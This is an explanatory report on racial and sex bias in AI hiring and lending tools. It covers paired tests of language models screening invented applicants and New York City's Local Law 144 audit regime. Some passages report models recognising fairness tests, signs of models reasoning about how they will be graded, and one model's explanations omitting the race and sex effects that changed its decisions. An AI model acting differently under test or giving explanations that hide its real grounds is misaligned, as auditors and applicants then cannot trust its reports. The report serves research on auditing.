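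Upstart, the two groups and the monitor jointly recommended that lenders publish a record of each personal loan, car loan, student loan and credit card, including the borrower's self-reported race and sex, as American mortgage lenders already do. They also suggested that government agencies give selected researchers access to more sensitive data in secure settings. With public loan records, outsiders could look for racial and sex disparities across many lenders without any company's permission, though they would still need more data to find out whether a better model was available.

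## Language models that screen job applicants

Upstart trained its model on loan records to predict a defined outcome. An employer can screen applicants with a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, without training it. The employer puts a résumé and a job advertisement into a prompt, the written input to the model, and asks for a score, a ranking or a yes-or-no answer. Researchers can buy access to the same model and test it with invented applicants, without the employer's permission. They have run many such tests, with conflicting results about which groups the models favour.

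### How a language model judges an applicant

A language model learns to predict the next word in vast collections of text and picks up associations from them, such as which names appear alongside which jobs and which adjectives writers use for nurses and engineers. This training uses no label such as "good employee", so a developer cannot fix the model by choosing a better label, as Obermeyer's team did with the hospital score. When an employer asks the model whether to interview someone, every word in the prompt can affect the answer, including the applicant's name, and even a small effect can change the decision on a borderline résumé.

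Developers then train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers. This training readily teaches the model not to write that one race makes better managers. It is less effective at preventing biased decisions, because a rejection without an explanation looks the same whether or not the applicant's name influenced it.

According to the review of earlier research in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), an early study by Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that language models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English. It also reported that instructions to be fair only masked the bias. The models' responses were more favorable when a prompt stated a person's group than when it only hinted at it.

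A model's internal signals can also differ between demographic groups even when its decisions do not. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found a pattern in models' internal numerical values that corresponds to expertise, and strengthening or weakening it changed how often the models chose to hire. Internal signals that influence hiring differed between demographic groups, although hiring rates did not differ significantly. Such a model would pass a test of its decisions but might fail with a different prompt.

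### Paired tests, from employers to prompts

Economists developed the paired test to study human employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies and found that distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

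With a language model, a researcher changes the name in the prompt and runs it again. Suppose a researcher submits 1,000 résumés, each once with a white name and once with a Black name. The model gives both versions the same answer in 950 cases. It accepts only the white version in 30 cases and only the Black version in 20. The gap is (30 − 20)/1,000, or 1 percentage point, and its standard error is

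√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

where b and c are the two kinds of split decision and n is the number of pairs. Here that gives 0.7 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 2.4. Chance could easily explain the gap.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested each model on 24,024 pairs in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, accepted only the white version in 953 pairs and only the Black version in 443. The gap is 2.1 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.8 to 2.4, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

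### Newer models often favour women and Black applicants

Early tests suggested that language models would repeat employers' discrimination. In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. Keita and colleagues report that these models favoured women's names in only 11.1% of cases.

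Gao and colleagues found that the direction of bias had often reversed in later models. They took the employer, title and location from about 6,000 real postings for entry-level jobs, invented candidates to match, and asked each of fourteen models from eight developers whether to advance the candidates to a phone interview. The table gives some of the gaps in percentage points.

| Model | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
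|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.1 in favour of white names | 1.9 in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.8 in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.0 in favour of Black names | 2.1 in favour of women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.7 in favour of Black names | 0.2 in favour of women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.4 in favour of Black names | No clear gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

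Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B had the largest racial gap in the study, 3.0 points in favour of Black names. The other models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-oss-120b, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama-3.3-70B, Grok-4.1-fast, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-5.1. None of the thirteen models released since 2024 significantly favoured white names.

The researchers suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected the old bias and then brought models closer to neutral. This fits the results for OpenAI's models, but the study did not examine how the models were trained, and only one of the fourteen dates from 2023. Gao and colleagues also point out that a preference for Black or female applicants is no more acceptable than the reverse. American law on disparate treatment protects white and male applicants too.

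### Company details that bring the gap back

Employers can tell a model not to discriminate, and in simple tests this works. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) examined whether it still works when prompts are more like those an employer would use. The tests used real information technology résumés and four warnings against bias. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma-2 27B, two sizes of Gemma-3 and Mistral Small 24B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in a test where the newer model rejected nearly everyone.

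With a simple prompt, the gaps in interview rates by race and sex were close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page to the prompt. With Meta's details, Mistral's racial gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, and those of the three large commercial models rose to between 6 and 9 points. Every racial gap favoured Black candidates over white ones, and the gaps by sex, which were generally smaller, favoured women. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

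Small changes to the task had effects that an employer would struggle to predict. Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before deciding removed the racial gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. The prompts generally lacked detailed job descriptions, so they were still simpler than the prompts many employers use.

The models' explanations gave no sign of the bias. In one scenario, Claude 4 Sonnet selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. The researchers searched its reasoning on the 63 résumés where changing the candidate's race or sex had reversed the decision, and found no mention of either. Reading such explanations would not reveal the bias to an applicant or an auditor.

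### Editing the model's internal values

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried changing the model itself. As a language model reads a prompt, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers ran prompts about white and Black people through each model and averaged the numbers for each group. The difference between the averages gives a direction that roughly tracks race, and they found one for sex in the same way. During screening, they moved every list to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction. For one direction, the formula is

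v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − m)u

where v is the original list, u is the direction, ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along it, and m is the midpoint. If prompts about white people average 3 on this measure and prompts about Black people average 1, the edit sets everyone's value to 2.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1. It also worked when the researchers replaced names with membership of a college's alumni network. Before the edit, the models favoured graduates of Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over graduates of Georgetown and Emory, a bias that removing names from résumés would not have prevented.

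The edit reduced accuracy only slightly in most models. Scores on a broad test of knowledge fell by 0.1 points for Mistral and 0.5 for Gemma-2, but by 3.7 for the smaller Gemma-3. The main practical limit is that the method requires control over the model's internal values, so the researchers could apply it only to the open models, which anyone can download and modify. An employer that rents a commercial model would need the developer to apply it. The study also covered only two racial groups and two sexes, and did not test for bias by age or disability.

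### Agents that act and ask for more evidence

An agent is software that uses a language model to take actions, such as rejecting an applicant or requesting another document. It could treat groups unequally by demanding more evidence from some, even if its final decisions were equal. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in hiring, lending and medical triage, using three Anthropic models, from the Haiku, Sonnet and Fable tiers, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Each invented profile appeared under six kinds of name, which were male and female names associated with white, Black and Hispanic people.

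The Haiku model returned a request for more information on 10 of 60 job applications with Black women's names and 5 of 60 with white women's names. Differences that large between six groups could easily arise by chance, but with only 60 decisions per group, the test could also have missed a real difference. Llama returned such requests far more often, in 42% to 50% of hiring decisions, again with no detectable difference between groups.

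In hiring, names affected scores by more than chance would explain in 4 of the 34 combinations of model, field and instructions that the researchers tested. Applications with white men's names scored lowest in all four, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. In one of them, the Sonnet model advanced 50.0% of applications with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names. The impact ratio of 0.77 fails the four-fifths rule, but it comes from just 24 invented profiles.

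An early draft of the study reported a much larger effect. The draft compared the gap between the highest and lowest scores among six groups with the gap between two runs of an identical prompt. Six random scores spread further apart than two. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected spread is 2.53 standard deviations for six and 1.13 for two, so the ratio would be about 2.25 even with no bias, compared with the draft's 2.4. The researchers corrected the error and warn that any test making the same comparison will show apparent bias even when there is none.

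AgentFairBench is still a limited test of agents because it used a single prompt for each decision and never fulfilled models' requests for more information.

Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, looked at everyday tasks instead. They had GPT-5.4 play 20 characters from each of several groups, defined by race, gender or politics, and choose between two reasonable actions. They found 506 situations in which the groups chose differently. For example, Native American and Pacific Islander characters preferred informal channels, such as text messages, over official forms. An assistant that made this assumption about a real user could leave that user with fewer records to support a later complaint. When the researchers repeated 306 situations with Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the groups' choices usually fell in the same order.

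The study shows that such stereotypes can appear in many settings, but not how common they are, because the researchers searched for situations that produced them and discarded the rest. The models were also role-playing members of a group rather than judging applicants.

The researchers then asked 500 American adults which cases most deserved review. Some participants dismissed stereotypes they believed. One objected to a result in which male characters called caregivers more often, explaining that women are "more attentive to children's needs for sure". Public review can therefore miss a bias the reviewers share.

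### Why the studies disagree

A model may favour one group for interviews and another for pay. Keita and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. All five models estimated salaries about 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. But DeepSeek-V3.1 had favoured women when Gao and colleagues asked it about interviews.

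The two versions also differed in wording as well as sex. Keita and colleagues described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic", because real résumés and references often follow this pattern. A follow-up with four models separated the effect of this wording from that of the name, title and pronouns. The masculine wording raised salaries in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role, while the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect in only four. A test that changes only names would therefore miss most of the effect, and changing everything at once would not show which change caused it.

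Readers may infer a person's class or education from a name as well as their race, and Morla and colleagues found that the class a name suggested closely followed the race it suggested. A first name can also suggest age, since a Dorothy is probably older than a Madison. An apparent racial gap may therefore be partly a response to class or age.

A test's design can also affect its result. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave the same applications to Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. The models rated candidates individually, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates in groups of four. The researchers planned 36 comparisons between racial groups across hiring, lending and triage. About two of these would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, and after correcting for this, the researchers found no significant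 gap. In hiring, shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points, with an interval that included zero.

Candidates listed first gained about a tenth of a place in the rankings, an effect at least comparable to that of any racial group. If a test always listed the white candidate first, researchers could mistake this effect for racial bias. The researchers nearly made a similar mistake in one comparison, where a change in the instructions seemed to lower ratings for Black names by 0.32 points out of 5. The Black names in that sample happened to be on weaker applications, and the effect almost vanished once the researchers compared identical applications.

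The models also recognised obvious tests. When four applications differed only in names that signalled race, the models always ranked them equal, and when asked the purpose of the request, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the equal rankings do not prove that they were hiding a preference. But this behaviour makes the simplest ranking test uninformative. For their main ranking results, the researchers used candidates of varying quality and rotated the names among them. The models then said without being asked that it was a fairness test only 2% of the time.

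These results are good evidence against large racial gaps in the five models under those conditions. They do not contradict the gaps Karvonen and Marks found, because these models were newer and the prompts contained no company descriptions.

### What developers publish about their own models

Developers' own reports on new models are little help to a hiring manager. OpenAI's 2026 report on GPT-5.6 describes a test in which a user gives a typically male or female name and then asks for something, such as a fairy tale. Another model, GPT-4o, rates whether the replies differ in ways that reflect harmful stereotypes. This test measures how the model treats its users, not how it judges applicants. OpenAI chose more than 600 prompts that tend to produce bias, then divided the result by ten to estimate the rate in normal use. An outsider would need data on real conversations to check that adjustment.

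The GPT-5.6 test compares only male and female names. OpenAI's earlier study, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, also covered four racial and ethnic groups and 66 tasks, but it too concerned the treatment of users.

One of Anthropic's 2026 model reports lists three tests under "bias and integrity". One covers political even-handedness, another covers election integrity, and the third, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when choosing between answers. Good results on such tests are weak evidence about hiring, because a model can answer questions about groups fairly and still treat applicants differently. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described the results of its standard safety tests, including those on bias, as mixed compared with Mythos 5.

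Developers could test hiring decisions more thoroughly than outsiders can, because they can edit a commercial model's internal values, test it before release and read its reasoning. OpenAI already checks that reasoning for signs that a model is thinking about how it will be graded. GPT-5.6 Sol showed more of these signs than GPT-5.5 on a group of tests, but almost none in a simulation of ordinary use. Placing résumés in such a simulation might avoid the problem that Vohra and Ravikiran found with obvious tests.

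Outside auditors choose their own questions and can compare competing products, as Gao and colleagues did with fourteen models. They need only black-box access to do this. But they usually cannot see the employer's prompt or the other software that handles applications before and after the model.

### Invented applicants and an employer's real ones

A paired test is good at detecting disparate treatment, but it can miss disparate impact. An employer's prompt might tell a model to prefer people with no gaps in employment. The model may then treat Emily and Ryan identically when their résumés match, yet reject a larger share of women overall because more of the women who apply have taken time off to raise children. That disparity would show up only in selection rates among real applicants.

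An employer could check individual decisions in its own records for bias. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes scoring each applicant again after replacing protected traits and known proxies with the values of the favoured group. If the decision changes, the software flags it for human review. In a test on census data, where an income above $50,000 stood in for a hiring decision, reviewing the 5% of decisions with the strongest signs of bias found 55% of the people harmed. But Barach did not test language models or real applicants, and the method misses any proxy the employer fails to list.

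Outsiders may get some of an employer's records when a law requires an audit, as in New York City, or when applicants sue, as they have sued the hiring-software company Workday.

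## New York City's law requiring bias audits of hiring tools

Researchers can test a language model with invented applicants, but only employers and their software suppliers know how real applicants fared. New York City's Local Law 144 requires some employers to publish part of that information. An employer that uses certain software to choose among applicants must have it independently audited for bias every year, post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

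The city enacted the law in late 2021. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection then wrote detailed rules, holding two rounds of public comment and delaying the start twice. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the department's web page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

### Which tools the law covers

According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence and is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion. Under the city's rules, software meets the second condition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

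Two department stores might rent the same program for scoring résumés. If the first interviews everyone who scores above 70, and the second bases 40% of its decision on the score and 60% on a manager's opinion, only the first needs an audit, even though both may reject nearly the same people. An employer can therefore avoid the law by changing its hiring procedure, or just by describing it differently, without changing the software.

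The law puts its duties on employers, although most of them rent their software from vendors. Wright and colleagues explain that a city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. As a result, employers must arrange the audits but often have neither the model nor its training data.

### How an audit proceeds

The employer must hire an auditor with no financial stake in the company or the result. If the tool accepts or rejects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If it gives scores, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group scoring above the median for everyone in the data. The audit must report impact ratios based on these rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women, but it may leave out ratios for groups that make up less than 2% of the data. It does not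 have to cover age or disability.

In a hypothetical example, a hotel chain hires an auditor to examine the software it rents to score applicants from 0 to 100. The auditor obtains records of past applicants, excludes those whose race or sex is unknown, and finds the median score of the remaining 1,000. The table gives the results by race. Its last two columns, which the law does not require, give the results for the 100 top-scoring applicants, whom the chain interviews.

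| | Applicants | Above the median | Impact ratio | Interviewed | Impact ratio for interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 400 | 220 | 1.00 | 52 | 1.00 |
| Black | 250 | 110 | 0.80 | 15 | 0.46 |
| Hispanic | 200 | 96 | 0.87 | 18 | 0.69 |
| Asian | 150 | 74 | 0.90 | 15 | 0.77 |

The published audit would show every group meeting the four-fifths rule, even though Black applicants get interviews at less than half the rate of white applicants. The median shows little about what happens near the top of the scale, where this employer makes its decisions. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, call the median unrealistic for this reason and want auditors to report gaps across the whole range of scores. Some audits already use more than one cutoff. For example, an audit of software the retailer Burlington used for one kind of job compared the top of three tiers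 with the lower two, then the top two with the bottom one.

The city's race and sex categories come from a federal workforce report that the EEOC voted to end in December 2026. The city may eventually have to define its own categories.

### Posting, notices and penalties

The employer must post a summary of the audit clearly and conspicuously in the employment section of its website. The summary must include the number of people left out of the calculations because their race or sex was unknown, and the date the employer first used the tool.

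The employer must also tell applicants that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. It can include this notice in the job posting or send it to each applicant by post or email. The notice must explain how to request another selection process or an accommodation. DLA Piper describes this as a right to "opt out", but according to Wright and colleagues, the employer does not have to offer an alternative unless another law requires one, for example because of a disability.

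Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. A single violation that continued all year could cost at most $547,500. Applicants cannot sue under the law.

The law requires an audit of even a perfectly fair tool, but it sets no standard of fairness, so an employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.3 can still comply. Other laws against discrimination still apply, including the city's own, which a separate city agency, the Commission on Human Rights, enforces. Unlike this law, Illinois amendments that took effect in January 2026 prohibit discriminatory uses of AI in employment (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

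The idea behind the New York law is that applicants will avoid employers with biased tools, and that employers and vendors will improve their tools to avoid embarrassment. Publicity seems to have pushed Microsoft, IBM and Face++ to improve their face classification. But in that case a single team tested the competing products on the same photographs and published the results together. Under Local Law 144, an applicant has to find each employer's audit and work out whether the audits are comparable.

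### Why so few audits appeared

Wright and colleagues tested how easily a job seeker could find the audits. About five months after enforcement began, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices about the tools from 13 (3%).

These figures cannot show how many employers broke the law, because nobody outside the companies knows how many used a tool the law covers. If 40% of the 391 employers did, only 12% of those roughly 156 had visibly posted an audit. If 5% did, nearly all of those roughly 20 had. Surveys suggest that hiring software is widespread, but they do not measure how much weight employers give its output.

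The study lists several explanations for a missing audit. The employer may use no such software, or may have decided that its software falls outside the definition. It may not have heard of the law. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may have kept the audit results private to limit its legal risk. It may also have posted the audit somewhere the students did not look. An employer with no notice on its website may also comply by sending notices directly to applicants. The websites do not show which of these employers are breaking the law, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

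Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audit results, because a discrimination case based on a published gap between groups could cost far more than the city's fines. No federal body has promised to protect employers from liability for what they disclose. Because the law's definition of a covered tool is unclear, a cautious company can argue that it doesn't have to publish anything.

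Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers responded to the law by avoiding AI hiring tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing it. It is hard to say whether their applicants benefited, because human recruiters discriminate too, and no law requires employers to audit their recruiters' decisions and publish the results.

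### The published audits

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites, because the city keeps no central collection. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations. Many reports covered several tools or jobs, so the researchers counted 116 separate audits. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had posted one.

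The researchers also had trouble preserving copies of the audits. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the earlier results. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved it properly. Of 25 reports from 2023, they could find a 2024 successor for only 13, although an employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit every year.

The reports often left out basic facts. The researchers could not find the date of first use in 86% of audits, although the law requires it. In 62%, they could not tell which jobs the tool was for, though the law does not explicitly require audits to say so. A few audits did not name the auditor. Without a version number, a reader who saw a ratio change between 2023 and 2024 could not tell whether the vendor had altered the tool.

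In 53% of audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. Of all the breakdowns by sex, by race and by both together, 23% contained a low ratio. In 41% of these, a group of non-white applicants had a rate below four-fifths of the rate for white applicants. The other breakdowns with low ratios showed no clear pattern.

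Wright and colleagues had found that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the 13 different reports they collected were above 0.8. Both findings can be true, despite appearing opposed, because the two studies counted different things. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of being low, an audit with 20 ratios would have a 56% chance of containing at least one low ratio. This is only a rough guide, because real ratios within an audit are not independent, but it means that a single low ratio is weak evidence against a tool, particularly if it concerns a small group. The high ratios do not prove that the tools are fair either, because employers with bad results had the most reason to decide that the law did not apply to them.

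An impact ratio is a group's rate divided by the highest group's rate, so it cannot exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained a ratio that did. Most of these audits came from one firm, DCI Consulting Group, whose method of combining data sometimes compared groups with one that did not have the highest rate. A similar problem can arise when a group makes up less than 2% of a company's applicants, because the rules let the company leave out that group's ratio even if the group has the highest rate.

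### Other employers' applicants and invented ones

An employer can use an audit that pools data from several companies renting the same tool. This makes sense for a small business with too few applicants for reliable statistics, but a large company's results can hide a small company's problem in the pooled data. In the invented figures below, a bank and a shop use the same software with different cutoffs.

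| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 450 of 900 | 450 of 900 | 1.00 |
| Shop | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.40 |
| Pooled | 500 of 1,000 | 470 of 1,000 | 0.94 |

The shop can post the ratio of 0.94. Gerchick and colleagues point out that an employer could even rely on an audit that included none of its own applicants, and that readers often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. Audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, seemed to share results from the same underlying analyses. The researchers could not establish why, but pooling data across employers is a plausible and lawful explanation.

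If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use "test data" instead, which the city defines only as data that does not come from an employer's actual use of the tool. About 16% of the reports used test data, 75% used historical data, and the rest did not make the source clear. Test data could work well in principle, for example in paired tests with realistic applications. But in one case the auditor used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores, so the results could not reveal anything about the tool. In another, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

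Some companies nevertheless presented such results as reassurance. One audit based entirely on test data came with a green, yellow and red dashboard in which every result was green. A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit apparently did not give the number of applicants in each group.

### Missing race and sex data

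In 83% of the audits, information on race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for far more applicants than it was available for. The law requires auditors to count these people but exclude them from the ratios. Excluding them can distort the ratios unless the tool treated them much like other applicants of the same race or sex. Applicants who decline to state their race may differ from those who state it, and nobody can check this from the published figures.

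Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing data could change each ratio. If a of the n applicants known to belong to a group were selected, and x applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between

a / (n + x) and (a + x) / (n + x)

The group's selection rate is lowest if all the unknown applicants belong to it and the tool rejected them all, and highest if they all belong to it and the tool selected them all. Dividing these rates by the highest selection rate of any group gives the bounds on the impact ratio.

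Suppose a tool selected 40 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, and the highest selection rate of any group is 0.5. The audit would report an impact ratio of 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. But suppose there are also 50 applicants whose group is unknown. If they all belong to this group, its true selection rate could be as low as 40 / 150, or 0.27, if the tool selected none of them, and as high as 90 / 150, or 0.60, if it selected them all. Its impact ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. At a ratio above 1, this group would have the highest selection rate, and the group now at the top would be the disadvantaged one.

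Under these assumptions, 70% of the reported impact ratios could fall below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. They also tried a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants divide among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. If the group in the example makes up 40% of known applicants, it would receive 20 of the 50 unknown ones, and its ratio would be between 0.67 and 1. On this assumption, 28% of the reported ratios could fall below 0.8.

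Both percentages show that many audits cannot support the conclusion that a tool meets the four-fifths rule, even if the audits' arithmetic is correct. They are not estimates of how many tools are biased, because both calculations still allow for the possibility that the tool rejected every unknown applicant in the group, which is also unlikely.

Auditors could narrow the range with almost no extra work by reporting how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected, as the researchers recommend. The employer already knows whom the tool selected. If the tool selected 15 of the 50 in the example, it rejected the other 35. At worst, the group contains all 35 rejected applicants and none of the 15 selected, which gives it a rate of 40 / 135. At best, it contains all 15 selected applicants and none of the 35 rejected, for a rate of 55 / 115. With the top rate still at 0.5, the impact ratio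 would lie between 0.59 and 0.96, which is less than 60% as wide as the previous range.

### The State Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. It found the system "ineffective". The department mostly waited for complaints, so the Comptroller's staff tested how complaints were handled. They called 311, the city's general helpline, about hiring tools, and 75% of these calls never reached the department. 311 told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

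The department had also reviewed 32 companies whose audits appeared in collections kept by academic and civil liberties groups, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and the posting of results. According to DLA Piper, the department had made these decisions without using its own enforcement workbook or consulting the city's technology office.

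The department's commissioner at the time had already told the city council, in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), that the department was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and that the previous city administration had given it no new resources for the law. She also said that it had received few complaints and would take an "education-first approach". But the small number of complaints is poor evidence of compliance when most test calls are misdirected. Applicants also cannot easily tell whether an employer gives a score more weight than any other factor, so they may not know whether they have grounds to complain.

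Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, describe the city's reply. They write for DCI Consulting, which has carried out many of the audits the law requires and so has an interest in how the city enforces it. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to give clearer instructions for complaints, keep proper records of them, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and sometimes interview employers or ask for demonstrations of their tools.

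The department declined to study why it receives so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations that the Comptroller's staff had identified. The main weakness therefore remains, because better handling of complaints does little about violations that applicants cannot see. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller found that the department could do so and rarely did.

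The city's approach may have changed in 2026. The department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, reports that the department has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its early priorities. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. Neither account describes a penalty under Local Law 144, and it is unclear whether the department has imposed one. *Local Law 25 of 2026* also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

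### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Local Law 144 bars auditors from having a financial stake in the client or the audit's result, but the client still chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor known for harsh reports may get less work. The client can also look for a firm whose methods suit it, a practice known as opinion shopping. The rules let auditors choose, for example, which period to cover, which employers' data to pool and which cutoff to use. An auditor could try several combinations and publish the most favorable result, with every number accurate.

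The published audits do not show how often this happens. Three firms, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting and BABL AI, produced 56% of the reports. Employers and vendors that published reports in both years almost always kept the same auditor. They may have been comfortable with the results, but keeping the same auditor also makes it easier to compare one year with the next. BABL AI stated whether tools "passed" its standards, even for a tool that had no race or sex data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which the firm had failed a tool. Its standards may have been lenient, or companies may not have published reports on tools that failed.

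An auditor paid by the company it audits can still disagree with that company, as Relman Colfax publicly did with Upstart. But two advocacy groups were also party to Upstart's agreement and could go back to suing Upstart. An auditor working under Local Law 144 normally has only one client to satisfy, and no outside party has to approve its appointment.

Gerchick and colleagues suggest licensing or accrediting auditors, preventing opinion shopping and paying people who find bias. Accreditation would help exclude firms that pass off random numbers as evidence, but an accredited firm would still depend on its clients. A city could weaken the link between an auditor's findings and its future income by assigning auditors itself and collecting the fees from employers. The city would then have to judge auditors' competence, and New York's own department admits that it lacks expertise in the subject.

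### Proposed changes to the law

Most of Gerchick and colleagues' ten proposed reforms concern what employers must disclose and where. They want employers to submit every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place and keep old versions. Audits would follow a standard machine-readable format, identify the version of the tool and explain where the data came from. Auditors would have to examine more protected groups, including disabled, pregnant and older applicants. They would also follow published guidelines for drawing conclusions from the figures, so that a word such as "passed" meant the same thing in every report.

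These changes would have saved the researchers much of their work, and some would be cheap. A central collection alone would let applicants compare employers and let officials see whose audit had expired. The researchers also want auditors to have more access to the tools, for example through a connection that lets them run any test without seeing the model's internal values. Access to an employer's full records of applicants and decisions would probably matter more for measuring selection rates.

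The strongest proposal is to require employers to register a satisfactory audit before using a tool. Currently, an employer can use an unaudited tool for years without anyone noticing. Registration alone would not end null compliance, because an employer that considers its software exempt would not register it. The city would also need a broader definition of the tools the law covers, or a rule requiring employers to declare any software that scores or ranks applicants and explain why they think it is exempt. The declaration rule would burden many small businesses, but the declaration could be short, and it would show for the first time how common these tools are.

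### One tool in a longer process

Even an excellent audit of one tool covers only part of an employer's hiring process. The hypothetical employer below receives applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women and selects among them in three stages.

| Stage | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio for the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé software | 500 of 1,000 | 450 of 1,000 | 0.90 |
| Automated video interview | 200 of 500 | 162 of 450 | 0.90 |
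| Manager's decision | 100 of 200 | 73 of 162 | 0.90 |

Each stage satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the employer hires 10% of the men and 7.3% of the women, an overall ratio of 0.73. Separate audits of the two automated tools would show no ratio below 0.8, and the law requires no audit of the manager. If a manager's choices instead offset a gap that the software created, an audit of the software alone would make the employer's hiring look worse than it is.

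In the Dutch student grants case, the gap between groups widened sharply after scoring, when staff chose whom to visit. Investigators learned this only because they followed students from the score to the home visit. Bias can also arise before anyone applies, as when Facebook shows a job advertisement mostly to men, and an audit that starts with the applicants cannot detect it.

An audit of the whole hiring process would require an employer to record each applicant's demographic group, their result at every stage and the final decision, and to give these records to the auditor together. Many employers already have most of this data in the software they use to manage applications. The audit would also have to cover any other automated tools and how recruiters respond to their scores. Employers would find it harder to avoid this kind of audit by changing the weight they give to one score, because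 it would compare the people hired with everyone who applied.

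## Mobley v. Workday: a court case as a form of oversight

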